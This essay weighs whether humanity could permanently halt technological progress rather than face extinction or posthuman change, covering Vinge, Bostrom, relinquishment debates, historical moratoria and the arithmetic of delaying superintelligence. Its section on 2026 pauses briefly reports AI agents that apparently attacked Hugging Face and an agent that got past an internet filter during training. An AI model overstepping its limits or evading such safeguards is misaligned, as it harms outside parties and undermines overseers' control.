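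Two Caltech professors reviewed Stent's book side by side. Max Delbrück, a biologist who had once directed Stent's research, thought Stent argued persuasively for an upper limit to progress. Richard Dickerson, a chemist, replied that Stent had overlooked the invention of farming. A hunter in 9000 BC, he argued, might have predicted that his neighbours would lose all initiative once they no longer had to hunt, but their surplus food fed craftsmen and later cities. Dickerson also objected that Stent was inconsistent, claiming that biology was at a dead end because its subject is finite and that physics was at one because its subject is infinite. Stent's claim about biology was also badly timed, since biologists learned to splice genes from one organism into another in 1973.

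Stent expected a few ambitious people, or Faustians, to remain and keep the economy running. Even if he was right about most people, those few might be enough to build the transhuman intelligence that he admitted would upset his forecast.

In 1993 Vinge had argued that stasis could come about without anyone choosing it if computer hardware stopped improving. *What If the Singularity Does NOT Happen* (Vinge 2007), the notes for a public talk, instead gives software as the cause. It describes an "Age of Failed Dreams" in which programmers never learn to exploit the hardware they have, and large automation projects fail so badly that no amount of money can hide it. Demand for better chips then falls, and manufacturers slow down even though physics would allow further progress. By 2040 in this scenario, elderly enthusiasts in retirement homes are asking where the Singularity is.

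Vinge described three ways history might continue from there. The nuclear powers might again threaten each other with mutual destruction, and this time carry it out. Or population might fall gently until everyone could live well, in a golden age like Stent's but with thousands of years to catch up on neglected insights. Or civilisation might repeatedly rise and collapse, which he called the Wheel of Time and found much more plausible than the golden age. He still thought the Singularity was the most likely outcome short of catastrophe.

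None of Vinge's three scenarios for a future without a Singularity is a lasting stasis. Even in the golden age scenario, he expected the species to "become something greater" after 20,000 or 50,000 years. The early symptoms he expected of a future without a Singularity have not appeared. He expected software to remain the work of human engineers, but Anthropic's models now write most of that company's code.

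Bostrom argues that difficulty alone would probably not stop progress permanently. If people can reach a posthuman condition one step at a time, difficulty only slows them down. It would block them permanently only if every route, through biotechnology and nanotechnology as well as AI, required systems so complex and so intolerant of error that nobody could build them by trial and error or test their parts separately. Engineers already build AI largely by trial and error, which counts against such a barrier.

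### Whether competition makes a ban impossible

Vinge thought that if progress did not stop by itself, nobody could stop it, because anyone who held back would lose to someone who didn't. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, he wrote that people could have only some influence over how the change begins. He compared it to an avalanche that a small push can set off, though nobody may know which push would send it in a good direction.

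His argument is strongest when each side expects the other to build. Suppose two rival countries are deciding whether to develop superintelligence. If each is sure the other will go ahead, holding back gives up any chance of winning and removes little of the danger, so both build. If each is sure the other will hold back, the decision depends on what the machine would do to its owner. It would still be worth having if it were like an ordinary weapon, but not if it would probably kill everyone, including the people who built it.

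Two of Vinge's assumptions are hard to reconcile. He says nobody can resist building superintelligence because it would give an advantage to whoever gets it first, but he also says humans would lose their place because no owner could control it. His claim that even terrified governments would keep building it fails if they fear the machine more than one another. Governments might still race if they disagree about the danger or can't check what their rivals are doing, but better evidence and inspections could then slow the race.

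Fisher and Severini (2025) argue in *Making AI Inevitable* that belief in a coming transformation helps create the competition. People who expect superintelligence to change everything have a strong reason to get it first, which gives their rivals a reason to hurry. Fisher and Severini want to add this "competition explosion" to the intelligence and speed explosions that Chalmers described. They note that Vinge had already called the Singularity inevitable in 1983, ten years before he used competition to explain why.

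Fisher and Severini also think the dispute over inevitability is largely about how to read history, so technical expertise cannot settle it. One of their examples is the American historian Henry Adams, who in 1904 extrapolated from the growth of coal extraction to a general law of acceleration. He later predicted that progress would become "a straight line to infinity" by 2025 at the latest. Fisher and Severini don't show that the present race would be easy to stop, because one company can't change what its competitors believe, but they give a reason to distrust forecasts of inevitability from people whose plans depend on them.

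### The Technological Completion Conjecture

Bostrom made a more careful claim of inevitability, which he called the Technological Completion Conjecture. He conjectured that unless scientific and technological work effectively ceases, people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could give them. The conjecture does not cover timing or order. Even if funders neglect one line of research, progress elsewhere may eventually make it easy enough to succeed with a tiny effort, or people may reach the same capability another way.

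He gives two ways the conjecture could be false. Some technology might be physically possible but too difficult to develop even with unlimited time. Or people might be able to develop it but never do so, even as they continue other research. Someone could also accept the conjecture and expect research to stop, which is the trilemma's stasis option.

If the conjecture is true, banning one technology can only delay it, so stasis would have to cover more than thinking machines. But Bostrom adds that having a capability does not imply using it. People might learn how to build a superintelligence and choose not to. This restraint would be harder to maintain than most, because a single builder could end it and the number of possible builders would grow as the work became easier.

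### Four demands on a permanent halt

Bostrom sets out what anyone who expects humanity to stop deliberately has to explain:

- how enough people become unwilling to continue, given the momentum of research;
- how the halt reaches every country and every underground group;
- how it survives for tens of thousands of years and beyond;
- how people bring all this about without methods that would themselves make the human condition posthuman.

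A disaster could quickly make people unwilling to keep developing technology, particularly if they could trace the disaster to a machine. But fear fades as the people who remember the disaster die, so a halt that began in fear may not last.

A universal ban looks less hopeless for AI than for most technologies. The most advanced chips come from a handful of factories, and the largest data centres use as much electricity as a city, so inspectors could find them. But better algorithms let smaller computers do the same work, so an enforceable ban has to restrict research as well as machines. According to Bostrom's *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), Yudkowsky and Soares propose such a ban through a global treaty against advanced AI, the computing infrastructure behind it and research into improved algorithms.

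Their treaty would have no end date, yet they seem to want humanity to build superintelligence eventually. They suggest first genetically engineering a team of exceptionally intelligent people to guide the work. So even the best-known advocates of a ban are asking for a very long delay rather than stasis.

A permanent halt would have to outlast every institution people have created. Writing is only about five thousand years old, so nobody has experience of enforcing a rule for fifty thousand. Someone who only wants to protect their grandchildren could settle for a much shorter halt, but that would not be the permanent stasis the trilemma requires.

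The demand about methods is the most original of the four. Bostrom mentions mind-control technology that removes people's desire for progress, and worldwide surveillance that keeps humanity on a fixed path. He counts any sufficiently radical change in human life as posthuman, even if human biology stays the same. Mind control would probably qualify by that standard. Surveillance is a less clear case, because people could still grow up, fall in love and die much as they do now, even if a government watched them all day. The stronger objection to a world under surveillance is that few people would want to live in it.

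### Relinquishment and the police state

Bill Joy, chief scientist of the computer company Sun Microsystems, made the best-known case for relinquishment in his *Wired* essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* (2000). He had become alarmed after meeting Kurzweil and reading a draft of his next book. Joy worried most about genetic engineering, nanotechnology and robotics. Nuclear weapons require rare materials and large plants, but he thought small groups might one day use these three technologies with little more than knowledge. What they produced could also copy itself, so one mistake or attack might spread without limit.

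Joy concluded that people should give up the most dangerous technologies by limiting their pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. The treaties against biological and chemical weapons encouraged him. Inspectors would need to verify compliance on an unprecedented scale. He also wanted scientists to take an oath like the Hippocratic one and to report colleagues who broke it.

Kurzweil replied, most fully in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), that giving up whole fields would require a totalitarian state and deprive sick and poor people of the benefits. He argued that it would also drive the work underground, where the least responsible people would continue it while those working on defences fell behind. He did support what he called fine-grained relinquishment, such as guidelines from the Foresight Institute, a nanotechnology organisation, against building tiny machines that could reproduce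 in the wild.

The two men agreed more than this exchange suggests. In October 2005 they jointly condemned the publication of the 1918 influenza virus's genome, which they compared to publishing the design of a weapon. Both believed that scientists should withhold some knowledge, but they disagreed about how much. Kurzweil's objection is convincing against a ban on all biotechnology, because thousands of laboratories use its methods. It is less convincing against a ban on training the largest AI models, because the data centres required are harder to hide than small-scale laboratory work.

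The investor Peter Thiel, who co-founded PayPal and the data company Palantir, also fears the people who would enforce limits on technology. In interviews and lectures, including a 2025 conversation with the *New York Times* columnist Ross Douthat, he warns of both a catastrophe caused by technology, such as nuclear war, and a world state that takes power by promising to prevent one, then keeps everyone safe by stopping technological development. Thiel thinks people worry too little about the second danger, and he cites the heavy regulation of nuclear power as an early sign of it. Douthat pointed out that such a state might find the surveillance tools Palantir had already built very useful.

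Thiel is right that a perfect and permanent ban might require something like a world state. But governments can forbid a single, easily detected activity without one. A global network of sensors detects nuclear explosions, and North Korea was the only country known to have tested a nuclear weapon in the first quarter of this century, even though no world government enforced this restraint. Countries still improved their weapons by other means, so the example supports the case for a limited agreement, not for stasis.

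### Restraint in the past

Vinge's claim that people will develop whatever gives them an advantage is partly a claim about history. Biologists have given the main counterexamples.

In 1974 Paul Berg and colleagues asked scientists everywhere to suspend certain experiments with recombinant DNA, which joins genetic material from different organisms, and researchers complied. The following February about 140 people met at Asilomar in California and agreed on safety rules that let most of the work resume. By 1978 researchers had made bacteria that produced human insulin. The moratorium shows that scientists can stop together when they think a technology may be dangerous, but it lasted months, and scientists then went on to develop the technology.

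Restraint over human cloning has lasted much longer. Dolly the sheep was born in 1996, and dozens of countries have since banned cloning babies. Nobody has produced a confirmed human clone, even though Chinese researchers cloned monkeys in 2018 by a similar method.

Refusal has been less successful with inheritable gene editing. An international summit called it irresponsible in 2015, but in 2018 He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. A Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison. His experiment showed that one scientist could break a norm that nearly all his colleagues accepted, though it did not start a race. In 2025 the American company Preventive announced that it had raised about $30 million to study whether embryo editing could be made safe.

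The worst failures to renounce a technology have been military. In 1899 several European powers promised not to use projectiles that spread poison gas, but by 1915 they were gassing each other's soldiers. The Soviet breach of the biological weapons treaty that encouraged Joy is even more troubling. The Soviet Union signed the treaty in 1972 and then secretly built the largest biological weapons programme in history, with tens of thousands of staff. Western governments did not learn its full extent until defectors described it around the end of the Cold War.

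These cases suggest that restraint lasts when a technology offers little money or military power and people can get most of what they want in other ways. Cloning fits this description because most people who want a child do not need cloning, and cloned soldiers would take twenty years to become useful. AI is already valuable to companies and armies at every stage of its development, so it resembles chemical and biological weapons more closely than cloning. But AI depends on huge data centres, which gives those trying to restrict it an advantage that the negotiators of the biological weapons treaty did not have.

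### The pauses of 2026

In February 2026, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, Anthropic abandoned its promise to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. It would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. The new policy follows Vinge's reasoning that holding back only lets someone else get there first.

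But accidents had more influence than policy. In July OpenAI found that a swarm of its AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that for two weeks the company suspended training aimed at releasing its latest models, and that it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. Six days later OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic also paused some of its riskier training for several weeks, according to its August post *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

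In September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He called for AI companies to admit outside evaluators, for the industry to agree on the pace of progress, and for countries to cooperate. Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, according to ETV Bharat.

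OpenAI soon stopped again. The Press Trust of India reported that an OpenAI agent had got past an internet filter during training, and that the company had paused other training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Its competitors carried on, with Anthropic releasing Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September and Google announcing Gemini 4 Argon on 30 September. Donald Trump said the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", though he and six technology companies signed a voluntary accord, with no legal force, on internal controls and outside auditors.

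These events refute the simplest form of Vinge's claim, since companies did delay their work in a race they wanted to win, but they do not show that anyone can stop for good. OpenAI said it would resume training once it was confident in its additional safeguards, Amodei asked for a slower pace, and no head of a leading company has offered to abandon superintelligence.

OpenAI's pause was of a kind Bostrom describes, in which a developer uses up its lead. He likes this kind because it needs no new authority and ends by itself when a competitor catches up. But this also means it cannot last long. Early in 2026 he thought any company's lead was only a few months.

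A government moratorium could last longer, but might exempt military projects and push the work into secret programmes. An international ban could prevent that only with strict enforcement, which might lead towards a totalitarian world system. Bostrom also worries that chips and algorithms would keep improving during a pause, so that AI would advance suddenly when the pause ended. The pause might also never end, if successive officials each preferred to leave the risk to their successors.

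### Stagnation as a catastrophe

A permanent halt might save humanity from superintelligence and still count as an existential catastrophe. In *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (2013), Bostrom listed permanent stagnation alongside extinction as a type of existential risk. He meant a future in which humanity survives but never reaches technological maturity, roughly the greatest productivity and control over nature that physics allows. Most of the good lives the future could have contained would never exist.

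On this view, transcendence is the only tolerable outcome of the three, because stasis loses nearly as much as extinction does. That conclusion depends on measuring loss against what humanity could have achieved. Suppose humanity stopped at about its present level, and ten billion people lived comfortably at any one time for a million years, each for eighty years. About 125 trillion people would be born, roughly a thousand times as many as have lived so far. It seems strange to call that a catastrophe of the same kind as everyone dying next year. Bostrom can reply that it is still a tiny fraction of what a civilisation spread across the galaxy could achieve. That reply will not persuade someone who does not think that people who never exist have lost anything.

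A more practical worry is that a world without further progress would keep the weapons it already had and gain no better defences against new diseases or large volcanic eruptions. Vinge's Wheel of Time shows how stasis could end in repeated collapse, or eventually in extinction.

### The cost of delay to people now alive

A halt would also affect people alive today. About 170,000 people die every day, most of them from disease and ageing, and a trustworthy superintelligence might cure both. Yudkowsky and Soares say that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence. Bostrom replies that everyone will die without it too, and compares building it to risky surgery on a patient who would otherwise die.

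His simplest calculation assumes that people now alive have 40 years left on average. If superintelligence kept everyone as healthy as a twenty-year-old, they would have about 1,400. If x is the chance that it kills everyone, launching it at once gives a higher average life expectancy than never launching it as long as (1 − x) × 1,400 is greater than 40, which is true for any risk below 97%.

Nobody has to choose between now and never, so Bostrom then asks how long to wait while researchers make the machine safer. Take a starting risk of 50%, and suppose that safety work removes a tenth of the remaining risk each year. Three rates are needed:

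- m₀, the yearly death rate before the launch, is 1/40, or 0.025;
- m₁, the death rate after a successful launch, is 1/1,400, or about 0.0007;
- r, the rate at which the risk falls, is −ln(0.9), or about 0.105.

With p₀ for the starting risk, the best waiting time is

t = (1/r) × ln[p₀(m₀ + r) / (m₀ − m₁)]

These numbers give 9.4 years. The same equations show what happens after shorter and longer waits.

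| Years of waiting | Risk at launch | Share of people now alive who die first | Average years of life from now |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0% | 700 |
| 9.4 | 19% | 21% | 910 |
| 20 | 6% | 39% | 813 |
| 50 | 0.3% | 71% | 429 |
| Never launch | – | – | 40 |

After 9.4 years, another year of research would lower the risk by about two percentage points. But 2.5% of people would die in that year, and about four-fifths of them would otherwise have survived the launch and gained centuries of life. The gain and the loss are about equal, so waiting longer has no further benefit.

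Small changes in the assumptions can reverse the answer. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also gives results for people who value each future year 3% less than the one before. The best wait in this example rises only to 11.3 years. But if the risk is 50% and research cannot reduce it, the best choice changes from launching at once to never launching. At a 3% discount, 1,400 years are worth only about 33 and 40 years are worth about 18, so a 50% chance of the longer life is worth less than a certain 40 years. The highest acceptable risk would also fall, from 97% to 33%, if superintelligence added only twenty years to the average life.

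The assumed death rate of 2.5% a year also overstates the harm of waiting. At that rate, about 200 million people would die in the first year, but the actual 170,000 deaths a day come to 62 million. A constant rate of 2.5% gives the right average remaining lifespan, 40 years, but most deaths actually come later, when people are old. Using today's rate of about 0.75% in the formula raises the best wait from 9.4 years to about 20. Twenty years is somewhat too long, because the death rate would rise as the people now alive aged, but the correction strengthens the case for patience.

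Bostrom suggests moving quickly until superintelligence is nearly ready, then pausing for months or a few years before using it widely, though he doesn't derive a policy from these figures. He favors a late pause because researchers would learn most once they could study the actual system. This advice assumes that somebody could still stop at that point, when the temptation to continue would be greatest. If the machine was already dangerous, even testing it might be unsafe.

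Others reject the whole approach. In *Full speed ahead!*, the mathematician Häggström objects that it leaves out future generations, who were central to Bostrom's earlier work. In 2003 Bostrom argued that even a very long delay could be worthwhile if it made extinction less likely. By that reasoning, a century's delay is a small loss and a permanent halt is a disaster. For people now alive, the two are almost the same, because nearly all of them would die before the century ended. Replying to commenters on *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom said he did not endorse the narrower view as a complete morality but wanted to find out what it implied.

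Those commenters also pointed out that death is not the worst possibility. The calculation counts a failed launch as no further life, whereas a machine that obeyed a cruel ruler could keep people alive in misery. But Bostrom points out that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would not necessarily kill everyone. One commenter asked why the main calculation ignored other ways to extend life, and Bostrom accepts that these could change the answer. He estimates that if medicine were about to slow age-related decline by 90%, people would lose less by waiting fifty years for safer AI than by waiting ten years with today's medicine. Medical research might therefore do more than a faster launch for someone who fears both death and superintelligence.

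Häggström also thinks the calculation misrepresents what people want, because few would accept even a 1% chance of everyone being killed in 2030 in return for living to a thousand, and many care what happens after their own deaths. He wants a solid majority of the world's population to consent before anyone launches a superintelligence. Binder (2021) found in *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* that a risk of a few per cent could be a rational gamble for humanity as a whole, but that selfish actors who valued their own survival should accept a higher one. This supports Häggström's demand, since leaving the decision to whoever is ahead could mean a launch at a level of risk that most people would refuse. A permanent halt also raises a problem of consent, because a majority that voted for one would be deciding for dying patients who would rather take the chance.

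## Whether the three outcomes cover every possibility

People who reject both extinction and transcendence need a permanent halt to technological change only if no other outcome is possible. Logic can settle part of that question, because a list of outcomes built from a series of yes-or-no questions leaves nothing out.

The three outcomes leave out a fourth possibility. If neither humans nor their descendants survive, the outcome is extinction. If they survive but technical development stops for good before the posthuman level, the outcome is stasis. If development continues and the survivors become posthuman, the outcome is transcendence. The trilemma has no name for the remaining case, in which technical progress continues but people stay as they are, perhaps alongside superintelligent machines.

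Defenders of the trilemma use its second premise, that unaltered humans cannot keep their place beside superintelligence, to rule out a fourth outcome in which such humans live on while technology advances. But humans could lose their place and still survive. The people of North Sentinel Island, in the Bay of Bengal, drive off most visitors. India could easily take the island, but it forbids outsiders to go there. The islanders have not died out, joined modern society or stopped technological change elsewhere. They survive because a far more powerful society leaves them alone, and defenders of the trilemma have to show that machines would not leave humans alone in the same way.

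### Two longer lists

In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom sorts possible futures into four families. Chalmers also listed four options in 2010, but his were for the place of humans in a world that already has machines more intelligent than they are, so his list excludes stasis.

| What happens | Trilemma | Bostrom | Chalmers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity dies out | Extinction | Extinction | Extinction |
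| Civilisation keeps collapsing and recovering | – | Recurrent collapse | – |
| Development levels off for good | Stasis | Plateau | – |
| People become posthuman | Transcendence | Posthumanity | Integration |
| Unaltered people live apart from superior machines | – | Probably posthumanity | Isolation |
| Unaltered people live among superior machines | – | Probably posthumanity | Inferiority |

Recurrent collapse is the least damaging omission. Bostrom points out that whatever causes the collapses would have to strike every advanced civilisation, including those that saw it coming, without ever killing everyone. The mechanism would have to be finely balanced, and each cycle is another chance for the pattern to end. If each cycle had a 10% chance of ending in extinction or a posthuman breakthrough, the chance of the pattern lasting 44 cycles would be about 1%.

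Isolation and inferiority are more serious omissions. Under isolation, people and machines have little or no contact, perhaps because one group lives in a virtual world. Under inferiority, they share a world, but the machines are far more capable. Chalmers preferred integration, in which people become superintelligent themselves. He thought isolation would cut people off from progress elsewhere and inferiority would make their lives much less significant. He thought inferiority might be more attractive, though, if the machines valued human happiness above all else.

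Most of these are reasons not to want an outcome, but they don't show that it can't happen. The exception is his suggestion that inferiority may be unworkable because the machines would run so much faster than people. Yet a difference in speed does not by itself prevent two kinds of creature from living together. Dogs have lived for thousands of years with a species whose plans they cannot follow, and many of them live well. But people also bred dogs to suit human tastes, and many pugs struggle to breathe as a result, so even inferiors who are treated kindly may be altered.

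### Living under benevolent machines

Bostrom's 2024 book *Deep Utopia* gives the fullest picture of a good life beside superior machines. He imagines a "solved world", in which mature technology and good government have removed today's practical problems. Machines do every job better and more cheaply than people. Many activities outside work also lose their point, because a pill replaces exercise and a machine could raise children more skilfully than their parents. The remaining sources of purpose he suggests include games, whose goals people set for themselves, and things that only count if a particular person does them, such as keeping a promise to a friend.

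The inhabitants could also redesign their own bodies and minds, so this is not quite a home for unaltered humans. Anyone who was bored, for example, could have the boredom removed. Each person would have to keep choosing to stay unaltered, even though a longer life and a better memory were available for free.

A harder problem is that people in this position would depend on machines they could not correct, and might not notice if the machines stopped caring about them. A 1% chance of that in each century would make it more likely than not within 7,000 years. The defender's best answer borrows from Häggström, who argued that a machine judges any change to its goals by the goals it already has. The same tendency that makes a paperclip maker dangerous would then make a kind machine reliable. This future is therefore possible, but it depends on giving the first machines the right goals, and nobody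 knows how to do that.

### Powerful tools without superintelligence

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who leads the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of powerful technologies, would rather not rely on machines being benevolent. In his 2025 essay *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that the danger lies in systems that combine high intelligence, generality and autonomy. A program that predicts the shapes of proteins is very good at that one task but does not act on its own, while a self-driving car acts on its own but can only drive. Aguirre would keep tools like these and forbid systems that are strong in all three respects. He proposes legal limits on how much computation companies may use to train and run a model, and strict liability for developers whose systems come close to combining all three properties.

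This differs from stasis because science and medicine would continue, with much help from machines. Keeping the three properties apart would be difficult, because engineers turned chatbots into agents largely by connecting them to other software and letting them run in a loop, and customers pay for these agents. Limits on computation also weaken over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, a fixed cap allows 243 times as much effective computation after five years, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

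Even a well-enforced ban might not keep people as they are. Better tools for biology would speed up the biological route to superhuman intelligence that Vinge described. Aguirre's plan might then lead to a slow transcendence under human direction. Many people would prefer that to a fast one, but it is still one of the trilemma's three outcomes.

### AI as a normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, doubt that any such emergency is coming. Their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology* compares AI with electricity. Factory owners at first replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor and gained little. The large gains came about forty years later, after owners rearranged their factories around many small motors. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to spread at a similarly slow pace, especially where mistakes are dangerous. They also expect more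 and more human work to consist of directing and checking machines.

They also reject Vinge's comparison of people with rabbits. They argue that the relevant measure is power over the environment, which people get mostly from technology rather than from better brains. Good AI tools give people more power too, so machines should be compared with people who have those tools. If they are right, the trilemma's second premise is false, and people can keep their place without altering themselves.

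Slow adoption protects only against changes that need customers. A company can use a new model in its own laboratory on the day it finishes training it, and the OpenAI agents that probably attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 did not have to wait for anyone to adopt them. Slow adoption also might not leave people in charge, since the gradual disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe happens through ordinary adoption, in which each purchase is sensible. Finally, Narayanan and Kapoor are writing about the foreseeable future, so someone could accept everything they predict for the next few decades and still expect the trilemma to arise in 2200.

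### Mixed populations

The outcomes might also differ from person to person, with some people altering themselves, others choosing not to, and machines living among them. *A World of Views* (Veitas and Weinbaum, 2014) describes such a society, made up of ordinary humans, cyborgs, independent machines, organisations that combine people with machines, and perhaps augmented apes and dolphins. Veitas and Weinbaum think that how these agents deal with one another matters more than what they are. Temporary coalitions, like those in open-source software projects, would replace fixed hierarchies such as nation states, and nobody would have to take part.

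The society Veitas and Weinbaum describe depends on abundance. They expect technology to remove the need to compete for limited resources, so that everyone can take survival for granted. But abundance depends on the size of the population as well as on supply. Bostrom notes that an uploaded mind might copy itself in minutes or hours. At one doubling an hour, and with enough hardware, a single upload would have more than ten billion copies within a day and a half. Even a civilisation spreading through space at the speed of light could not keep up with a population that kept doubling, because the volume it reached would grow only with the cube of time. Somebody would have to limit copying, and a society of voluntary coalitions has no obvious way to do that.

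The Amish are a more encouraging example than this arithmetic suggests. About 400,000 of them live in North America, in communities that decide for themselves which technologies to accept. They have refused much of modern life for generations, even though they can see their neighbours enjoying it, and their numbers are growing fast. The US Supreme Court accommodated them in 1972 by allowing Amish parents to take their children out of school after the eighth grade.

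Unaltered humans would be in a weaker position than the Amish, who live under laws made by people much like themselves and sell things their neighbours want to buy. Still, the Amish show that a small group can live beside a much more powerful society without joining it. This makes a mixed population the most believable of the proposed fourth outcomes, though it is unclear how long it would last.

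### How loose criteria rescue the trilemma

A defender of the trilemma can reply that all these worlds are posthuman anyway. In *The Future of Humanity*, Bostrom applies that word to a condition of society as well as to individual beings. A society is in a posthuman condition if at least one of these is true:

- it has more than a trillion people;
- life expectancy is over 500 years;
- a large fraction of people have mental abilities more than two standard deviations above the present human maximum;
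- most people have nearly complete control over what their senses take in, most of the time;
- psychological suffering has become rare;
- something else has changed as much as any of these.

Bostrom admits that the definition is vague and arbitrary, and says it doesn't require anyone to modify human nature.

| Possible world | Posthuman condition? | Have people themselves changed? |
|---|---|---|
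| Doctors stop ageing, and nothing else changes | Yes | Only in how long they live |
| A trillion people like us live across the solar system | Yes | No |
| A kind superintelligence looks after unaltered humans | Almost certainly | No |
| People use powerful tools but ban superintelligence | Not at first | No |
| Altered people, unaltered people and machines live together | Almost certainly | Some of them |

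The final criterion is so broad that nearly every candidate for a fourth outcome eventually meets it. This makes the trilemma nearly true by definition, since humanity must either die out, see its condition change profoundly at some point, or never see it change that much. But the trilemma then no longer supports the conclusion that people must become something else to survive. A retired postman whose garden is tended by a superintelligent machine would count as living in a posthuman condition, even though he is still an ordinary human.

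The criteria also describe a less alarming change than the word "posthuman" suggests. Bostrom observes that there are at least a thousand times as many people now as before farming, and that they live perhaps three times as long. His threshold of a trillion people is only about 150 times the population when he wrote. If a hunter-gatherer had drawn up a similar list, we would probably already count as posthuman.

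These criteria blur a distinction that the philosopher Nordmann (2007) draws in *If and Then* between technology that adapts the world to people with limited bodies and minds and technology that would remove those limits altogether. He argues that most technology is of the first kind, and in his view none of the second kind exists yet. Plumbing and farming make the world easier to manage, and even a pacemaker or a pair of glasses helps a person who is otherwise the same. Nordmann accepts that people change along with their tools. But if he is right about the difference, a society could develop its technology for a very long time without anyone becoming posthuman in the stricter sense that the trilemma requires.

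### From "eventually" to "soon"

A defender of the trilemma could also concede that a fourth outcome could exist for a while but deny that it could last. Bostrom argues that the longer the period, the less likely a technological civilisation is to stay within the human condition throughout. He draws the human condition as a narrow band on a graph of all possible levels of development. A line that stays inside the band looks natural over a century but very odd over a million years.

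Suppose, for illustration, that humanity has a 5% chance of leaving the human condition in the first century, whether by dying out or by becoming posthuman. In later centuries, that risk might stay the same, halve every century, or fall more slowly, to a half of its original level in the second century, a third in the third, and so on. The table gives the chance that humanity has never left the human condition.

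| Centuries | Risk stays at 5% | Risk falls slowly | Risk halves each century |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% | 95% |
| 10 | 60% | 86% | 90% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 77% | 90% |

With a constant risk, leaving is practically certain within ten thousand years. If the risk halves each century, the chance of remaining never drops below about 90%, because 5%, 2.5%, 1.25% and so on add up to only 10%. With the slowly falling risk, the sum grows without limit, so humanity does eventually leave, but the chance of remaining falls to 50% only after about 56 million years.

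So the argument from the long run works only if the risks do not shrink too quickly. Bostrom recognises this for recurrent collapse, which he says must end unless the chance of breaking out falls towards zero fast enough. He gives reasons why the risk of extinction might fall, such as settlements around other stars or the guidance of a superintelligence. But these would probably bring about a posthuman condition themselves, so they are of little use to anyone who wants humanity to stay as it is. A very stable political order could make the risk of change shrink, but that would be stasis, which is hard to make permanent. Bostrom also allows that a posthuman civilisation might fall back into the human condition, so becoming posthuman, unlike extinction, may be reversible.

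All this gives some support to the trilemma as a claim about the very distant future, but none to the claim that people now alive face the choice. At a constant risk of 5% a century, it would take about 1,350 years to reach a 50% chance of leaving our present condition. Someone who expects a 50% chance within thirty years, roughly the period Vinge gave, must assume an annual risk of about 2.3%, some 45 times higher. Only evidence about AI itself could justify that figure.

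Bostrom notes that the claim that the transition will be sudden is logically separate from the claim that it will come soon. He also points out that the forecast date has receded by about a year every year, from 2000 for Good to 2023 for Vinge and 2045 for Kurzweil. These missed or distant dates are a reason to ask what the next forecast is based on, though they don't refute it.

### Seeing past the horizon

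Vinge's claim that nobody can see past the arrival of superhuman minds seems to rule out any list of what comes after. Veitas and Weinbaum think people can hardly guess what even one mind a thousand times more intelligent than ours would be like. They write that the present process will "most probably not yield the scenarios that we project", whether good or bad. But a few pages later they say that their own World of Views is highly probable under abundance, so they, like Vinge, have trouble keeping to the limits they set on prediction.

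Bostrom replies that predictability comes in degrees. Anyone who can rule out even one scenario has made a prediction of sorts. The distant future also isn't always harder to predict than the near future. We may not be able to say where a traveller will be an hour after she sets out, but we can easily predict that she will arrive within five hours. Similarly, a beginner playing chess against the world champion can't predict any of the champion's moves but can be fairly sure who will win.

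These examples work because we know the traveller's destination and the champion's aim, but nobody knows what a superintelligence would want. The objection therefore applies to only one part of the trilemma. We need no foresight to say that humanity will either survive or not, and a complete list of possibilities remains complete however little we can predict. But the trilemma also includes the claim that the fourth possibility will not happen, which is a prediction about how minds far beyond ours would treat people who had stayed the same. If the horizon is as opaque as Vinge said, nobody can know whether that prediction is true.

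Michael Crow and Daniel Sarewitz, who study science policy, argued in 2001 that planning should rely on a capacity to learn, attention to the present and resilient institutions rather than on prediction. Bostrom answers that each of these depends on prediction too. Lessons from the past are useful only if they will still apply, and someone has to judge in advance which institutions will be resilient. This seems right, but Crow and Sarewitz still have a good practical point, since an institution that can cope with several outcomes is more useful when nobody can tell which one is coming.

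A related complaint is that the word "singularity", in its mathematical sense, seems to describe equations rather than nature. A simple formula for the speed of water circling a drain divides by the distance from the centre, so it gives an infinite speed at the centre, but no water moves infinitely fast. People also use the word more loosely to mean only that technology will transform human life very quickly. The usual evidence for that is a set of exponential curves, but the same data may fit a curve that later flattens out.

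The physicist Theodore Modis argues that growth in nature always follows an S-shaped curve, which is very hard to tell apart from exponential growth early on. Suppose one quantity doubles every year from a starting value of 1, while another starts the same way but has a ceiling of 1,000. After five years they stand at 32 and 31. After ten they are at 1,024 and 506, and after fifteen at 32,768 and 970. In 2018 Andrey Korotayev, who studies long-run historical trends, found that a curve fitted to Kurzweil's list of milestones reaches infinity in 2029. He interpreted that date as the point where acceleration gives way to slowing down.

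If neither the literal nor the loose sense of "Singularity" works, it may be best to drop the word. This would change the trilemma very little, since it only requires that machines far surpass people before growth levels off. Modis's law doesn't specify the level at which growth stops, and nothing in it suggests that this level is near human intelligence.

### "If" and "then"

Nordmann has a different complaint, about how people argue from possible technologies. A writer begins with an "if", such as that people may one day conquer ageing, and follows it with a "then" about something that needs attention now. By the end, the reader has stopped asking whether the "if" is likely. It is reasonable to say that if doctors could abolish ageing, withholding the treatment might be like murder. Nordmann objects when this turns into the charge that anyone who doubts the research today is an accomplice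 to murder.

He thinks such arguments waste scarce ethical concern on implausible futures while real developments go unexamined. Global warming is his example of how to proceed. People first satisfied themselves that the trend was real, or at least highly plausible, and then looked for ways to slow it, rather than starting with the ethics of life in a world under water.

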